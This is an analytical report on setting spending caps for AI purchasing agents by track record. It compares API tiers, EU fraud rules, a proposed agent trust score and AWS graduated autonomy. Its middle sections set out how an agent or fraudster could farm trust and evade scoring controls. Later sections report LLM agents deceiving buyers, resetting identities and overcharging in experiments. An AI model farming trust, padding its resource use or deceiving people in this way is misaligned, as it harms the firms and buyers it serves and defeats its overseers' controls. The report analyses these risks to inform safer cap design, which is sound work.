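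The record in these schemes belongs to the customer's whole organisation, so nine careful agents can earn a higher cap that a tenth then misuses. Google counts spending on all its cloud services, so a firm's storage bills can raise the cap on its AI use. OpenAI's criterion is total purchases, which never fall, so it cannot move an account to a lower tier.

A record of payments can also leave out real use. In *Gemini API billing account is stuck on Paid Tier 1*, a customer complained that Google had paused their service at the $250 cap, although they had used about $246 of the API and needed only $100 of spending to move up a tier. The customer was using free start-up credits and asked whether those counted as payment. The complaint is unverified, but it fits a rule that counts money paid.

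### Fraud rates and exempt payments

Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), lets payment providers with lower fraud rates skip an identity check on larger online payments. Providers in the EU normally have to confirm a payer's identity with this extra check, such as a code sent to the payer's phone, but they can skip it for payments they judge to be low-risk.

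| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate, card payments | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates its rate over the past 90 days:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments of the same type

The European Banking Authority's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* explains that the fraud rate covers payments of every size. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.10% can exempt only payments up to €100, even if none of its larger payments were fraudulent.

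A provider that handles €1 billion of remote card payments in 90 days can exempt payments of €100 if its fraud is no more than €1.3 million. To exempt payments of €500, it must keep fraud to €100,000 or less. It has to cut fraud thirteenfold to raise the limit fivefold, so the requirement tightens faster than the limit rises. At OpenAI, by contrast, the cap rises faster than the price.

Besides keeping a low fraud rate, the provider has to check each payment as it happens. If it finds warning signs such as unusual spending, malware or an odd location, it cannot treat the payment as low-risk, however good its record.

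This record is harder to fake than a payment history. Auditors review the calculation, the provider has to count fraud even when it recovers the money, and much of the evidence comes from victims. The payment total is easier to influence. Adding harmless payments lowers the fraud rate, and the regulation's wording appears to count transfers between a customer's own accounts.

The scheme's weakness is that it withdraws the exemption slowly. A provider has to tell the authorities as soon as its rate goes over the limit, but it loses the exemption only after two consecutive quarters above it. It can then regain the exemption after one good quarter. Regulators can tolerate this because each exempt payment is small and the provider is a supervised business. A firm that waited two quarters before lowering the cap of a misbehaving purchasing agent could lose $600 a day for 180 days, or $108,000.

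The regulation also has a simpler exemption that doesn't depend on the provider's record. Providers can skip the check for payments up to €30 if, since the last check, the customer has paid no more than €100 in total or made no more than five payments. Only a new check restores this allowance, and a long run of small payments never increases it.

The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), Parliament plans to vote on 14 December 2026, but most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

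### A points system for agents' payments

The EU scheme rates companies that handle payments, while Sharif (2026), in *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions*, proposes rating each AI agent that makes them. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed it, and lists the March version as an individual submission that no IETF group had taken up. Sharif also has a commercial interest, since the draft would have the scores kept by AgentPass, a product connected with Sharif's company, CyberSecAI.

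An agent's score runs from 0 to 100 and has five equally weighted parts:

- whether someone has verified the agent's code against its specification
- the share of its past payments that went through without an anomaly, dispute or reversal
- how consistent its amounts, recipients and timing are
- how long it has been registered and active
- how few anomalies it has had, and how mild they were

The system then adds a bonus of half a point for every successful payment, up to 30 points. The score determines the agent's level. The table adds the earliest day an agent could reach each level and the firm's exposure at that level, assuming a three-day detection lag.

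| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Daily limit | Earliest day | Exposure over three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | 0 | $150 |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 7 | $1,500 |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 21 | $15,000 |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 51 | $600,000 |

The dates come from minimum waits of 7 days at L1, 14 at L2 and 30 at L3. The daily limit covers any 24-hour period, so an agent can't spend one day's allowance just before midnight and another just after.

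An agent loses 2 points for attempting a payment over the limit, 5 for an anomaly, 10 for a failed identity check, 15 for probing, and 20 for three or more anomalies at once. An anomaly might be a payment more than five times the agent's average, more than ten payments in a minute, or a payment outside the agent's usual hours. Probing means making at least three payments in an hour that each exceed 85% of the per-payment limit, and it also triggers an immediate block.

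Two more rules apply to developers who have several agents. Payments between agents of the same developer earn no bonus, so a developer can't build up trust by sending money back and forth. The second rule caps the combined spending of all of a developer's agents. Without it, 100 agents at L1 could together spend $5,000 a day.

These rules can penalize an honest agent. If the purchasing agent at L2 places three $90 orders within an hour on a busy day, the system treats the orders as probing and deducts 15 points, which take 30 successful payments to earn back. The bonus for a successful payment also ignores its size, so splitting a $40 order into forty $1 orders earns 20 points instead of half a point.

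### What it costs to reach the top

Sharif acknowledges that a patient adversary who behaves legitimately for more than 60 days can reach L4. The draft's waiting periods allow this in 51 days, and they are the main obstacle because the points are easy to earn. An agent that scores zero for time registered and full marks for everything else has 80 points, the minimum for L4. It could also earn its full bonus with 60 one-dollar payments, which take about six minutes at the permitted rate of ten a minute.

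The waits are only a small obstacle to a fraudster, who can start 50 agents on the same day and wait 51 days for all of them. The payments can go to a supplier that the fraudster also owns. Sharif's rule against self-dealing covers agents of a single developer, so a second account under another name gets around it unless someone discovers the connection. A second account also gets around the limit on a developer's combined spending, and the credit card ring in New Jersey invented thousands of people.

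At L4, the fraudster could steal a full day's allowance quickly without making an unusually large payment. If the agent's payments have averaged $100, it can make payments of up to $500 without triggering the rule on size. At ten a minute, $500 payments would reach the $200,000 limit in 40 minutes. Sharif requires extra auditing at this level, but the auditing would have to catch the theft within those 40 minutes.

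Sharif argues that keeping up a legitimate operation for 60 days may cost more than the fraud would bring in. One day at the top limit yields up to $200,000, so the operation would have to cost more than $3,900 a day over 51 days to exceed that, and making a few small payments a day costs far less.

A high score also protects an agent that starts to misbehave. The system adds the bonus before it limits the total to 100, so an agent with full marks has 130 points but scores 100. The largest penalty subtracts 20 points, which leaves the score at 100. If the agent also lost all 20 points for its anomaly history, it would score 90 and stay at L4. Idle agents get similar protection. Sharif expects 90 days without activity, which subtracts 30 points, to drop an agent effectively to L0, but an agent with 130 points would still score 100. The system removes the penalty once the agent becomes active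 again.

The draft's secrecy rules leave some information visible to people who could misuse it. Outsiders can't see an agent's marks for each of the five parts, which stops them from finding the weakest part and gaming it. But the agent's owner can see them, and in trust farming the owner is the fraudster. Anyone who knows an agent's identifier can also look up its level and spending limits without logging in. A thief could use this to find agents that can spend $200,000 a day and steal their payment credentials.

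### Slow promotion and fast demotion

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* (August 2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a design that avoids some of these problems. AWS uses it to decide what an agent may do, not to set spending caps. Every agent starts on probation, where it can only read and list information. In the second tier it can write, but people approve its high-risk actions. In the third it can execute and modify things while the system flags anomalies for review. In the top tier it has full access, and people check its work only afterwards.

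The system scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance with rules 20% each. To make promotion hard, the system requires the score to stay above a threshold for all 50 actions. That threshold is five points above the score at which the agent would drop back. This gap stops an agent near the boundary from moving up and down repeatedly. For example, an agent in the second tier needs 76 to enter the third, and drops back if its score then falls below 71.

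AWS's rule demotes an agent immediately if its safety score falls below a minimum or if the system detects an injection, meaning text planted to hijack the agent. The separate safety minimum matters because an agent with zero for safety and full marks for everything else would still average 80, which is high enough for the third tier, "Trusted". Sharif's score has no such minimum, so an agent can make up for a terrible anomaly history with points from elsewhere.

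Operators' decisions also affect the safety score. If they reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score can't exceed 70 and its total can't exceed 94, which is below the 96 required for promotion to the top tier. The system also slips test cases with known right answers into a small share of the agent's work. Both checks provide the firm with evidence that doesn't depend on the agent choosing easy tasks, although an agent that could recognise the test cases could behave well only on those.

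AWS's window counts actions and has no minimum time, which is its main weakness. An agent that takes ten actions a minute completes 50 in five minutes. Bad behaviour also drops out of the score after 50 more actions, unless the firm keeps its own longer record. Sharif's waits would help by giving people time to discover problems that the automatic score missed.

Immediate demotion doesn't remove the detection lag either. A false invoice can look like a successful order, with a known supplier and a normal amount, and the agent keeps its tier until somebody notices.

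Under a separate AWS rule, a delegated action gets the lowest tier of any agent in the chain, so an agent on probation can't use a fully trusted agent's good record to do something it isn't allowed to do itself.

For money, the equivalent would be the lowest cap in the chain. If the purchasing agent has a $100 cap and asks a colleague with a $600 cap to buy something, the limit would be $100. This isn't enough by itself, because a budget, unlike a permission, gets used up. The purchasing agent could ask six colleagues to spend $100 each, for a total of $600. The firm would also have to count every delegated purchase against the requesting agent's cap, as Zhang's system does with a helper's use of tokens and computing time.

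### What does the record measure?

Payment history shows that a customer can pay, which is useful to OpenAI or Google because they sell to many strangers. It is much less useful to a firm setting caps for its own agents, because they all pay with the firm's money. The purchasing agent's payments would go through just as reliably if it bought things nobody wanted.

Time on the system shows patience. It has some value because each extra day gives the firm another chance to catch an agent that is already misbehaving, and the wait stops fraudsters who need money quickly. Time does little against an agent that behaves well until it reaches the cap it wants.

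A low fraud rate comes closest to measuring harm, but it reflects only the harm that people have found. A firm also has far fewer transactions to calculate it from than a payment provider does. An agent that makes four payments a day has made only about 200 by day 51, and a record that short may not prove much.

Conduct scores are more detailed, but they describe how the agent behaved under its present cap. An agent limited to $10 a payment has never had the chance to steal $50,000, so its record can't show that it would refuse. Even a well-meaning agent may have a clean record only because no fraudster bothered to target it while its cap was small, and a higher cap makes it worth targeting.

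None of these measures shows how much an agent needs. If the purchasing agent behaved well under Sharif's scheme, it could spend $5,000 a day after three weeks and $200,000 a day after 51 days, although it never needs more than $600.

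## How much does a clean record prove?

A clean record is good evidence that an agent rarely makes mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a larger cap before it misbehaves.

### Mistakes at random

Suppose an agent goes wrong on each payment with a small, fixed probability p, whatever happened on earlier payments. The chance of n clean payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The firm doesn't know p, but it can work out how high p would have to be for a clean run of this length to have only a 5% chance of happening:

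(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, a firm can be fairly confident after 100 clean payments that its agent goes wrong on no more than 3% of payments, and after 1,000 on no more than 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that.

If a mistake can cost the firm up to the payment limit, the firm should expect to lose at most about 3/n times that limit per payment, where n is the number of payments in the agent's clean record. If the limit rises tenfold, the agent needs a clean record ten times as long to keep this bound the same.

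In Sharif's scheme, an agent earns its full bonus after 60 successful payments, but that record is evidence only that its failure rate is at most about 5%. At the lowest paying level, where the limit is $10 a payment, the expected loss is at most 50 cents per payment. At the top level, where the limit is $50,000, it could be $2,500. Showing that the loss at this level is also at most 50 cents would take 300,000 clean payments, or about 205 years at four a day. The bonus stops growing after 60 payments, even though more payments would still add a lot of evidence. A shop could judge the record better itself, because the scheme's public lookup returns the number of payments an agent has made and its success rate.

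For the purchasing agent, it is easier to count days. Misuse takes three days to detect, so an episode can cost up to $300 under the $100 daily cap. After 90 clean days, the chance of an episode starting on any given day is at most about 3.3%, so the expected loss is at most $10 a day. Under a $600 cap, an episode could cost up to $1,800, and the agent would need 540 clean days to keep the expected loss at or below $10 a day.

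A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so 158 payments with one mistake support the same limit as 100 clean ones. A rule that sends an agent back to zero after any mistake therefore throws away useful evidence, at least if the mistakes are honest.

### What counts as another trial?

The rule of three assumes that the payments in the record are representative of future payments. An agent's payments can violate this assumption in several ways.

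A new model or new instructions may have changed the agent, and the firm can only guess how much of the old record still applies. If the firm counts only payments by the current version and updates the model every 60 days, an agent that makes four payments a day never has more than 240 on record. Even with a clean record, the upper limit on its failure rate then never falls below about 1.25%.

Sharif's scheme does little to reflect such changes. An agent with full marks and the full bonus has 30 points to spare, so it would still score 100 after completely failing the check of its code. Under the scheme, developers should also replace an agent's cryptographic key every 90 days without resetting its score, which is reasonable because a new key changes how the agent proves its identity but doesn't affect its behaviour.

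The work may have changed too. Two hundred orders of paper from the same supplier are close to one trial repeated 200 times, so they show little about how the agent would handle an urgent order for a machine part from a supplier it has never used. Similarly, if ten copies of an agent each make 100 clean payments on similar invoices, their 1,000 payments don't reliably limit the failure rate to 0.3%, because the copies may never have met the kind of invoice that fools them all.

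Raising an agent's cap increases its risk of being deceived more than its risk of making simple mistakes. A higher cap attracts fraudsters, but the agent may be as likely to misread a $10 invoice as a $10,000 one.

A payment counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a problem with it. The last three days of the purchasing agent's record shouldn't count yet, because misuse takes three days to detect. If the firm's checks catch only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to about 6/n.

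### An agent that waits

An exploiter is an agent that will misuse its cap when the gain is greatest, either for its own aims or because a fraudster controls it. If it behaves perfectly until the cap is high, its record looks the same as an honest agent's.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows what follows:

odds of an exploiter after the record = odds before × (chance of this record from an exploiter ÷ chance of this record from an honest agent)

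If both kinds of agent always produce a clean record, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose 10 of the firm's 100 agents are patient exploiters and the other 90 never go wrong. If the firm started out thinking an agent had a 10% chance of being an exploiter, it should still think so after each agent has made 1,000 clean payments.

A clean record can count slightly against an agent. If the 90 honest agents each have a 0.5% chance of a mistake on any day, only about 70 of them will have clean records after 51 days. All 10 patient exploiters will too, so a firm that promotes only agents with clean records would choose from a group that is 12.5% exploiters, up from 10%.

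A clean record is informative when an exploiter would have acted differently. *Collateral and Reputation* (2025) gives an example from lending. If the price of an asset pledged as security drops, the borrower is more tempted to default and give up the asset, so one who still repays is signalling honesty. Payments that the purchasing agent had no chance to divert are like repayments when the asset is worth far more than the debt, because an exploiter would have made them too. Refusing a fake supplier's offer of a secret commission is better evidence, though a patient exploiter might refuse a small bribe to protect its chance at a much larger theft.

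### Cashing in on a reputation

Economists have studied this kind of imitation since the early 1980s. One puzzle then was that reputation seemed to have no value in games with a known last round. In the last round a player has no reputation left to protect, so it cheats. Everyone expects this, so behaving well in the round before gains nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a little uncertainty about what the players want. If others think a player might be benevolent, even a selfish player has a reason to act benevolently early on.

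Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, applied similar reasoning to trust. One person must decide whether to rely on another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge the other's reliability only by their actions. The other person can therefore benefit from building a reputation through useful services, and at some point may benefit from exploiting it. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, describe two versions of Sobel's model. In one, the stakes of each round are random. In the other, a lender chooses the size of each loan to a borrower who may be a friend or an enemy, and the loans grow gradually.

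Even a patient enemy in Sobel's model has reason to cheat eventually, because the game lasts a limited number of rounds and a good reputation becomes less useful as the end approaches. When the stakes vary by chance, the enemy can also wait for an unusually large round, such as the purchasing agent's busy day. If the firm allows $600 on busy days and $40 on others, an exploiter has good reason to behave on the $40 days and steal on a busy one.

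Impatience plays a larger part in *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), which models two partners who are unsure of each other, set the stakes together and each decide over time whether to cooperate or betray. Starting with small stakes and raising them lets good partners cooperate, however pessimistic they were about each other at the start.

Hua and Watson's version more closely resembles a firm with an AI agent, because one side sets the stakes. In each period, a manager chooses a level of trust between 0 and 1, and the agent then cooperates or betrays. Cooperation pays both sides in proportion to the level. Betrayal gives the agent a one-time gain, also in proportion to the level, but costs the manager money and ends the relationship. The game has no last round, but both sides discount the future at a rate r. If r is 10% a day, cooperating forever is worth about 10 days of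 cooperation now. An agent whose gain from betrayal is worth more than that will eventually betray, and the manager's choice of trust levels affects only when that happens.

Such an agent compares betraying now with cooperating a little longer and betraying at a higher level. It is indifferent when

growth rate of the level = r − 1/x

where x is its gain from betrayal, measured in days of cooperation at the same level. If r is 10% a day and x is 30 days, the level can rise by about 6.7% a day before waiting becomes the better choice. For an agent with an x of 12 days, the limit is only 1.7%. The 1/x is there because the agent earns something while it waits, so the level has to rise more slowly than the discount rate.

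In equilibrium, the most tempted agents betray first, while the stakes are low, and the stakes rise more slowly as these agents leave. A clean record is then informative, because some bad agents reveal themselves by betraying early. When more of the agents are bad, the manager starts with lower stakes and raises them more slowly. In one of Hua and Watson's examples, the formula gives starting stakes of about 30% of the maximum if a third of agents are good, and about 17% if a fifth are.

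### The temptation to speed up

A manager cannot expose every exploiter in the first period by setting a low level and promising to raise it very slowly. If the manager kept that promise, betraying immediately would be as good as waiting. But if every exploiter betrayed in the first period, the manager would know that any remaining agent was good and would have no reason to keep the level low. Exploiters who expected the manager to raise the level straight away would therefore wait.

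In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999, journal version 2002), the partners can follow the best plan without revising it, and good and bad types separate quickly. The types separate more slowly in Watson's other paper, where the partners can revise the plan as they learn about each other.

Software that enforces a cap could give a firm this kind of commitment, but only if managers can't override it. A manager who moves the purchasing agent straight to the top of the schedule after three clean months is rewarding behaviour that an agent waiting to exploit a higher cap would also choose.

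Some experiments with people fit the theory. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had pairs play two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Larger stakes in the second round could encourage cooperation, provided they were "not too much larger" than in the first. Hua and Watson describe an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2019), in which people who knew little about each other's motives built trust when they could start small. The people in these experiments may be less patient or more principled than an exploiter with a copy of the rules.

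### How long would an exploiter wait?

Sharif's scheme raises the daily limit from $50 to $200,000, or 4,000-fold, in as little as 51 days. An exploiter that steals one day's limit can take $50 immediately or $200,000 on day 51. If d is the value today of a dollar tomorrow, waiting is better when

d⁵¹ × $200,000 > $50

This is true whenever d is above about 0.85, so stealing at once is better only for an exploiter that discounts the future by more than about 15% a day. Such an exploiter values $100 in a week at less than $33 today. Few people are that impatient unless they expect to be caught.

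The exploiter could also strike at a level in between. The table shows how impatient it would have to be to strike at each level rather than wait for the next.

| Wait | Days | Rise in daily limit | Daily discount that makes striking better |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 to L2 | 7 | 10-fold | Above 28% |
| L2 to L3 | 14 | 10-fold | Above 15% |
| L3 to L4 | 30 | 40-fold | Above 12% |

An exploiter with a discount of 13% would wait until L3 and steal $5,000 a day, while one with a discount below 12% would wait until the top level. These figures understate the appeal of waiting because they exclude anything the exploiter earns in the meantime.

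The risk of being shut down reduces the value of waiting, just as extra impatience would. If the firm replaces or catches agents at a rate of 5% a day, an exploiter has only a 7% chance of lasting 51 days, but its expected gain from waiting that long is still about $14,600, compared with $50 on the first day.

Caps would have to rise very slowly to remove the incentive to wait before stealing. With a discount of 1% a day, the 4,000-fold rise would have to take at least 825 days, and the purchasing agent's move from $100 to $600 at least 178 days. A fraudster with a discount of 10% a year would wait up to 17 years for that sixfold rise, so no practical schedule would make early theft the better choice for someone that patient.

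The calculation assumes an exploiter that knows the schedule and keeps the same aim for 51 days, so it gives no evidence about whether AI agents behave this way. The assumption fits a human fraudster who controls an agent better than it fits most agents acting alone. Experiments on language models give some evidence about how agents themselves behave.

### What the firm gains from the wait

An exploiter does useful work while it waits. At a gain of 10 cents on each dollar of good orders, the purchasing agent needs 75 ordinary days to cover the $300 it could steal under the $100 cap. This work can offset the theft only when the cap is small, since 51 days of it earn $204, far less than a limit of $200,000.

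Hua and Watson's model supports the same conclusion. In the model, the manager prefers exploiters to keep working until the level is near its peak if betrayal harms her less than it benefits the agent, and to betray at the start if it harms her more. Theft usually falls in the second case, because the firm loses at least what the thief gains and then has to clean up.

The wait also gives the firm time to investigate. If its checks have a 2% chance each day of exposing an exploiter, they will catch it within 51 days about 64% of the time. This assumes that there is evidence to find. A fraudster may leave traces while preparing, such as a supplier with the same owner as the agent's account, but an agent that would misuse a large cap and has made no preparations leaves nothing in the payment records. Sharif requires enhanced auditing only at the top level, after the exploiter has finished waiting.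 Auditing would be more useful during the 30 days before promotion.

The wait screens out careless and impulsive agents too. Suppose 10 of 100 agents are exploiters: five are patient, and five have a 10% chance each day of misbehaving. After 51 days, almost all of the impulsive ones will have revealed themselves, and the share of exploiters will have fallen from 10% to about 5%. Longer records will hardly reduce it further.

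It is less clear that the prospect of a good reputation improves new agents' behaviour. Diamond's *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* studies borrowers tempted to choose excessively risky projects. If enough borrowers in a market are bad, reputation does not improve the choices of those with short histories. It helps only once a borrower has built a good name worth protecting.

Screening has to be very effective to justify a large increase on safety grounds alone. Under the $100 cap, the 10 exploiters could steal $3,000 in three days. If the firm then raises everyone who passed to $600, the five patient exploiters could steal $9,000 in the same time. To keep a sixfold increase from raising the possible loss, screening would have to remove at least five-sixths of the exploiters, and it can't do that when half of them are willing to wait.

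## Do AI agents manufacture need or trust?

The exploiters in those calculations already want a larger cap and plan how to get it. But an agent could pick up the habit of padding its resource use or farming trust without any plan. Training could reinforce the habit, the agent could learn it on the job, or a firm could spread it by copying its best-funded agents.

We found no experiment in which an agent could get a larger cap later by using more now. The closest evidence comes from simulated markets, games over shared resources, and two investigations of recent AI systems.

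### How the habit could arise without a plan

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes whatever an agent did in its successful runs more likely in future. Suppose each training run covers two weeks of work, and the cap rises after a week of heavy use. In a tenth of the runs, the agent happens to waste money in the first week. It then has a larger cap in the second week and succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 60% in the other runs. If training makes each kind of run more common in proportion to its success,

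odds of padding after a round of training = odds before × (0.9 ÷ 0.6)

The odds of padding grow by half each round, so it would spread from 10% of runs to about 56% after six rounds and more than 85% after ten, even though no agent reasoned about its cap. Real training is messier, and training on single tasks with separate budgets wouldn't produce the effect.

An agent can also learn during a long deployment without any change to the underlying model, because it usually keeps notes or receives summaries of earlier work. If the notes record that the cap doubled after a week of heavy spending, and that the firm then stopped blocking orders, the agent may spend heavily again. Current agents may be slow to learn this way. In *R³-Bench*, many agents kept their existing strategy even after feedback from their tools. But agents can easily share notes, so only one would have to learn that heavy spending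 can raise the cap.

Padding can spread by copying, even if no agent learns to pad. Suppose a firm has 100 agents, and the five that pad their use have the largest budgets. Every quarter, the firm retires the ten agents with the smallest budgets and replaces them with copies of the ten with the largest, including their instructions, notes and caps. The number of padding agents rises from five to ten in the first quarter and then by ten each quarter, reaching half the firm after five quarters. The padding may be plain inefficiency, such as instructions that make an agent reread the same files. A cap that follows use rises just as it would for real demand, and the managers may believe that they are copying their most productive agents.

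Clearing an agent's notes would remove a habit it had learned on the job, but not one that came from training. If the firm had copied the habit as part of a set of instructions, it would have to find and change those instructions in every copy.

### Sellers with a rating to protect

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested whether agents exploit a reputation system. They built an online market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In each of ten rounds, sellers chose what to make and how to describe it. A high-quality item cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, then gave the seller a thumbs up or down.

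Cheating was the most profitable strategy in every round. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item sold honestly and $6 on a low-quality item sold as high-quality. With a production budget of $18 a round, it could earn $16 from four honestly sold high-quality items or $54 from nine falsely sold low-quality ones. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's sales.

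Nobody told the sellers to cheat, but their instructions gave profit as their only aim, stated that they could advertise any quality, and included an example calculating the profit from a false description. The experiment therefore shows what agents do when someone points out an opportunity to cheat, and is weaker evidence of whether they would look for one.

To detect manipulation, Lei and colleagues interviewed every seller in every round. Each question offered an exploitative answer and a compliant one, and the software kept the interviews out of the sellers' memories so that they wouldn't affect later rounds. Ten sellers answered each question in ten rounds, giving 100 answers per question in each run. The table shows averages over five runs.

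| What the interviewer asked | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|
| Would you cheat while ratings lag behind your sales? | 16.2% |
| Would you cut prices to gain a high rating quickly, potentially to use it later? | 23.2% |
| Would you sell low quality at the start, while buyers know nothing about you? | 43.4% |
| Would you escape bad reviews by returning under a new identity? | 63.4% |
| Would you switch to low quality in the last round? | 100% |

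The 23% and 16% are therefore shares of answers, not of sellers who did these things. The question about buying a rating comes closest to trust farming, but the market fixed all prices, so no seller could have cut them. An honest shop offering an opening discount might also choose the exploitative answer, since only a remark in brackets mentioned using the rating later. The question about new identities described every seller as having many bad reviews because of its own fraud, whether or not this was true.

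The sellers' actions are better evidence. They sold or tried to sell low quality as high in 26% of the units they listed, about 132 per run, and reset their identities about 11 times per run. This is still far less cheating than we would expect from sellers interested only in profit, who would have lied about every item. Deception also appeared more often in sellers' written reasoning in rounds 8 to 10, as reputation theory predicts near the end. Human sellers do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), who found that negative feedback on eBay rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

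In a second version of the market, a seller could back its description with a warrant, meaning an $8 stake on a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a worse item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If p is the chance of a challenge, cheating under a warrant pays less than honesty when

6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4

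False sales fell from 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from about 13% of sales to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. But warrants were optional, and buyers also bought goods without them. A seller determined to cheat could have continued without offering a warrant, so part of the improvement came from sellers' willingness to use them.

Lei and colleagues then posted bad news in a channel that sellers could read. When the news was of higher fees or a loan payment due within days, sellers made at most one false sale per run with warrants and seven to ten without. After news of a price war, warrants made little difference (8.0 false sales against 9.8). The experiment can't show whether pressure makes agents dishonest, because even without warrants these runs had far fewer false sales than the original market, which had 45.8. All these figures are rough, since there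 were only five runs per condition.

The identity resets are the most worrying result for caps set agent by agent. A firm that ties a record to an agent's name can lose track of the agent when it returns under another name, so the firm should tie the record to whoever controls the agent.

### Experts who overstate the need

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) comes closer to manufactured need. It studies simulated markets for expert services, where the expert, like a car mechanic, knows better than the customer what the customer needs. In one version, experts had to solve the customer's problem but could bill for the larger treatment when a small one was enough. The AI experts always overcharged unless the researchers had given them a preference for fair outcomes.

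Experts that preferred the greatest total gain also overcharged, because an inflated bill moves money from the customer to the expert without changing the total. When customers could verify the treatment, these experts were the most honest.

The purchasing agent is in the expert's position when it tells the firm that a part is urgent. Instructing it to value the firm's total profit might discourage it from wasting money, but might not discourage it from overstating its need in order to get money that would otherwise go to another department. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the experts' inflated bills brought them immediate income and no larger allowance in later rounds.

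### Four agents and two places

Agents can also ask for too much because they predict badly. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents share a resource that can serve only one or two of them at a time. The game is based on economist W. Brian Arthur's puzzle about a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. In every round, each agent either requests a unit or stays out, without talking to the others. It wins a point if it requests and there is room, or if it stays out and the system is overloaded. Otherwise it loses a point.

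Mori and Johnson ran the game 43 times, for 30 to 100 rounds each, with 154 agents in total. The agents knew the capacity and could see how many had made requests in the last five to ten rounds. With four agents and room for two, the system was overloaded in 72.5% of rounds with larger models and 53.8% with smaller ones. If each of the four agents had tossed a coin to decide whether to make a request, three or more would have made one, overloading the system, in an average of 5 out of 16 rounds, or 31.25%.

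This was probably a shared misprediction rather than strategic inflation. An agent lost a point every time it made a request in an overloaded round, and capacity never grew in response to demand, so asking for more brought no later benefit. The agents probably reasoned alike from the same short history. If the bar was quiet last night, for example, they all conclude that it will be quiet tonight. They also learned little from feedback. Three agents made a request in every round and never received a unit.

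The personalities in the agents' instructions also had a large effect. With only one place available, three cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, about the same as random choice, while three optimistic agents did so in 89%.

The comparison between larger and smaller models is less reliable because the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how the agents randomised their choices. Two of the reported figures also conflict, unless they come from different runs. Overloading a system with room for two takes at least three requests, so if four agents overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in a group that contributed to an overload in only 21% of rounds on average.

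The danger of similar reasoning doesn't depend on those figures. If N agents each make a request with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions,

variance of total requests = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their total requests is 3.7 times what it would be if they decided independently. Suppose each of a firm's ten agents asks for $600 on one day in ten. If they decide independently, five or more will ask on the same day about once in 600 days. If they all respond the same way to the same news, all ten will ask together on one day in ten, for a total of $6,000. The firm could set a sensible cap for each agent and still be unable to pay for them all at once.

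### Bidding for a share

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied agents that did have a reason to inflate their demands. They used the Kelly mechanism, a method for dividing network capacity, in which each agent names a sum, pays it and receives a matching share:

payoff = value of the whole resource × (own bid ÷ all bids) − own bid

Suppose two agents each value the resource at 2. If both bid 0.5, each gets half, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can do better by changing only its own bid. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but keeps 0.9, so the higher bids gain the pair nothing. But each agent has an incentive to bid more, because its best response to a bid of 0.1 is about 0.35, which leaves it with about 1.2.

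The agents, which ran on Google's Gemini Pro, bid according to what their instructions told them to maximise. When told to consider only the current round, they settled at the equilibrium, where bids are high. Yao and colleagues then wrote instructions that explained the gain from lowering bids together and told agents to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones. Over three trials of ten rounds, the two agents moved to low bids that gave them nearly the best combined payoff.

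Yao and colleagues describe this as a tendency to cooperate, but the instructions had told the agents the strategy. Without that explanation, agents told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they started. Larger groups cooperated when they could see each agent's bid, but behaved erratically and didn't reach the cooperative outcome when they could see only the total.

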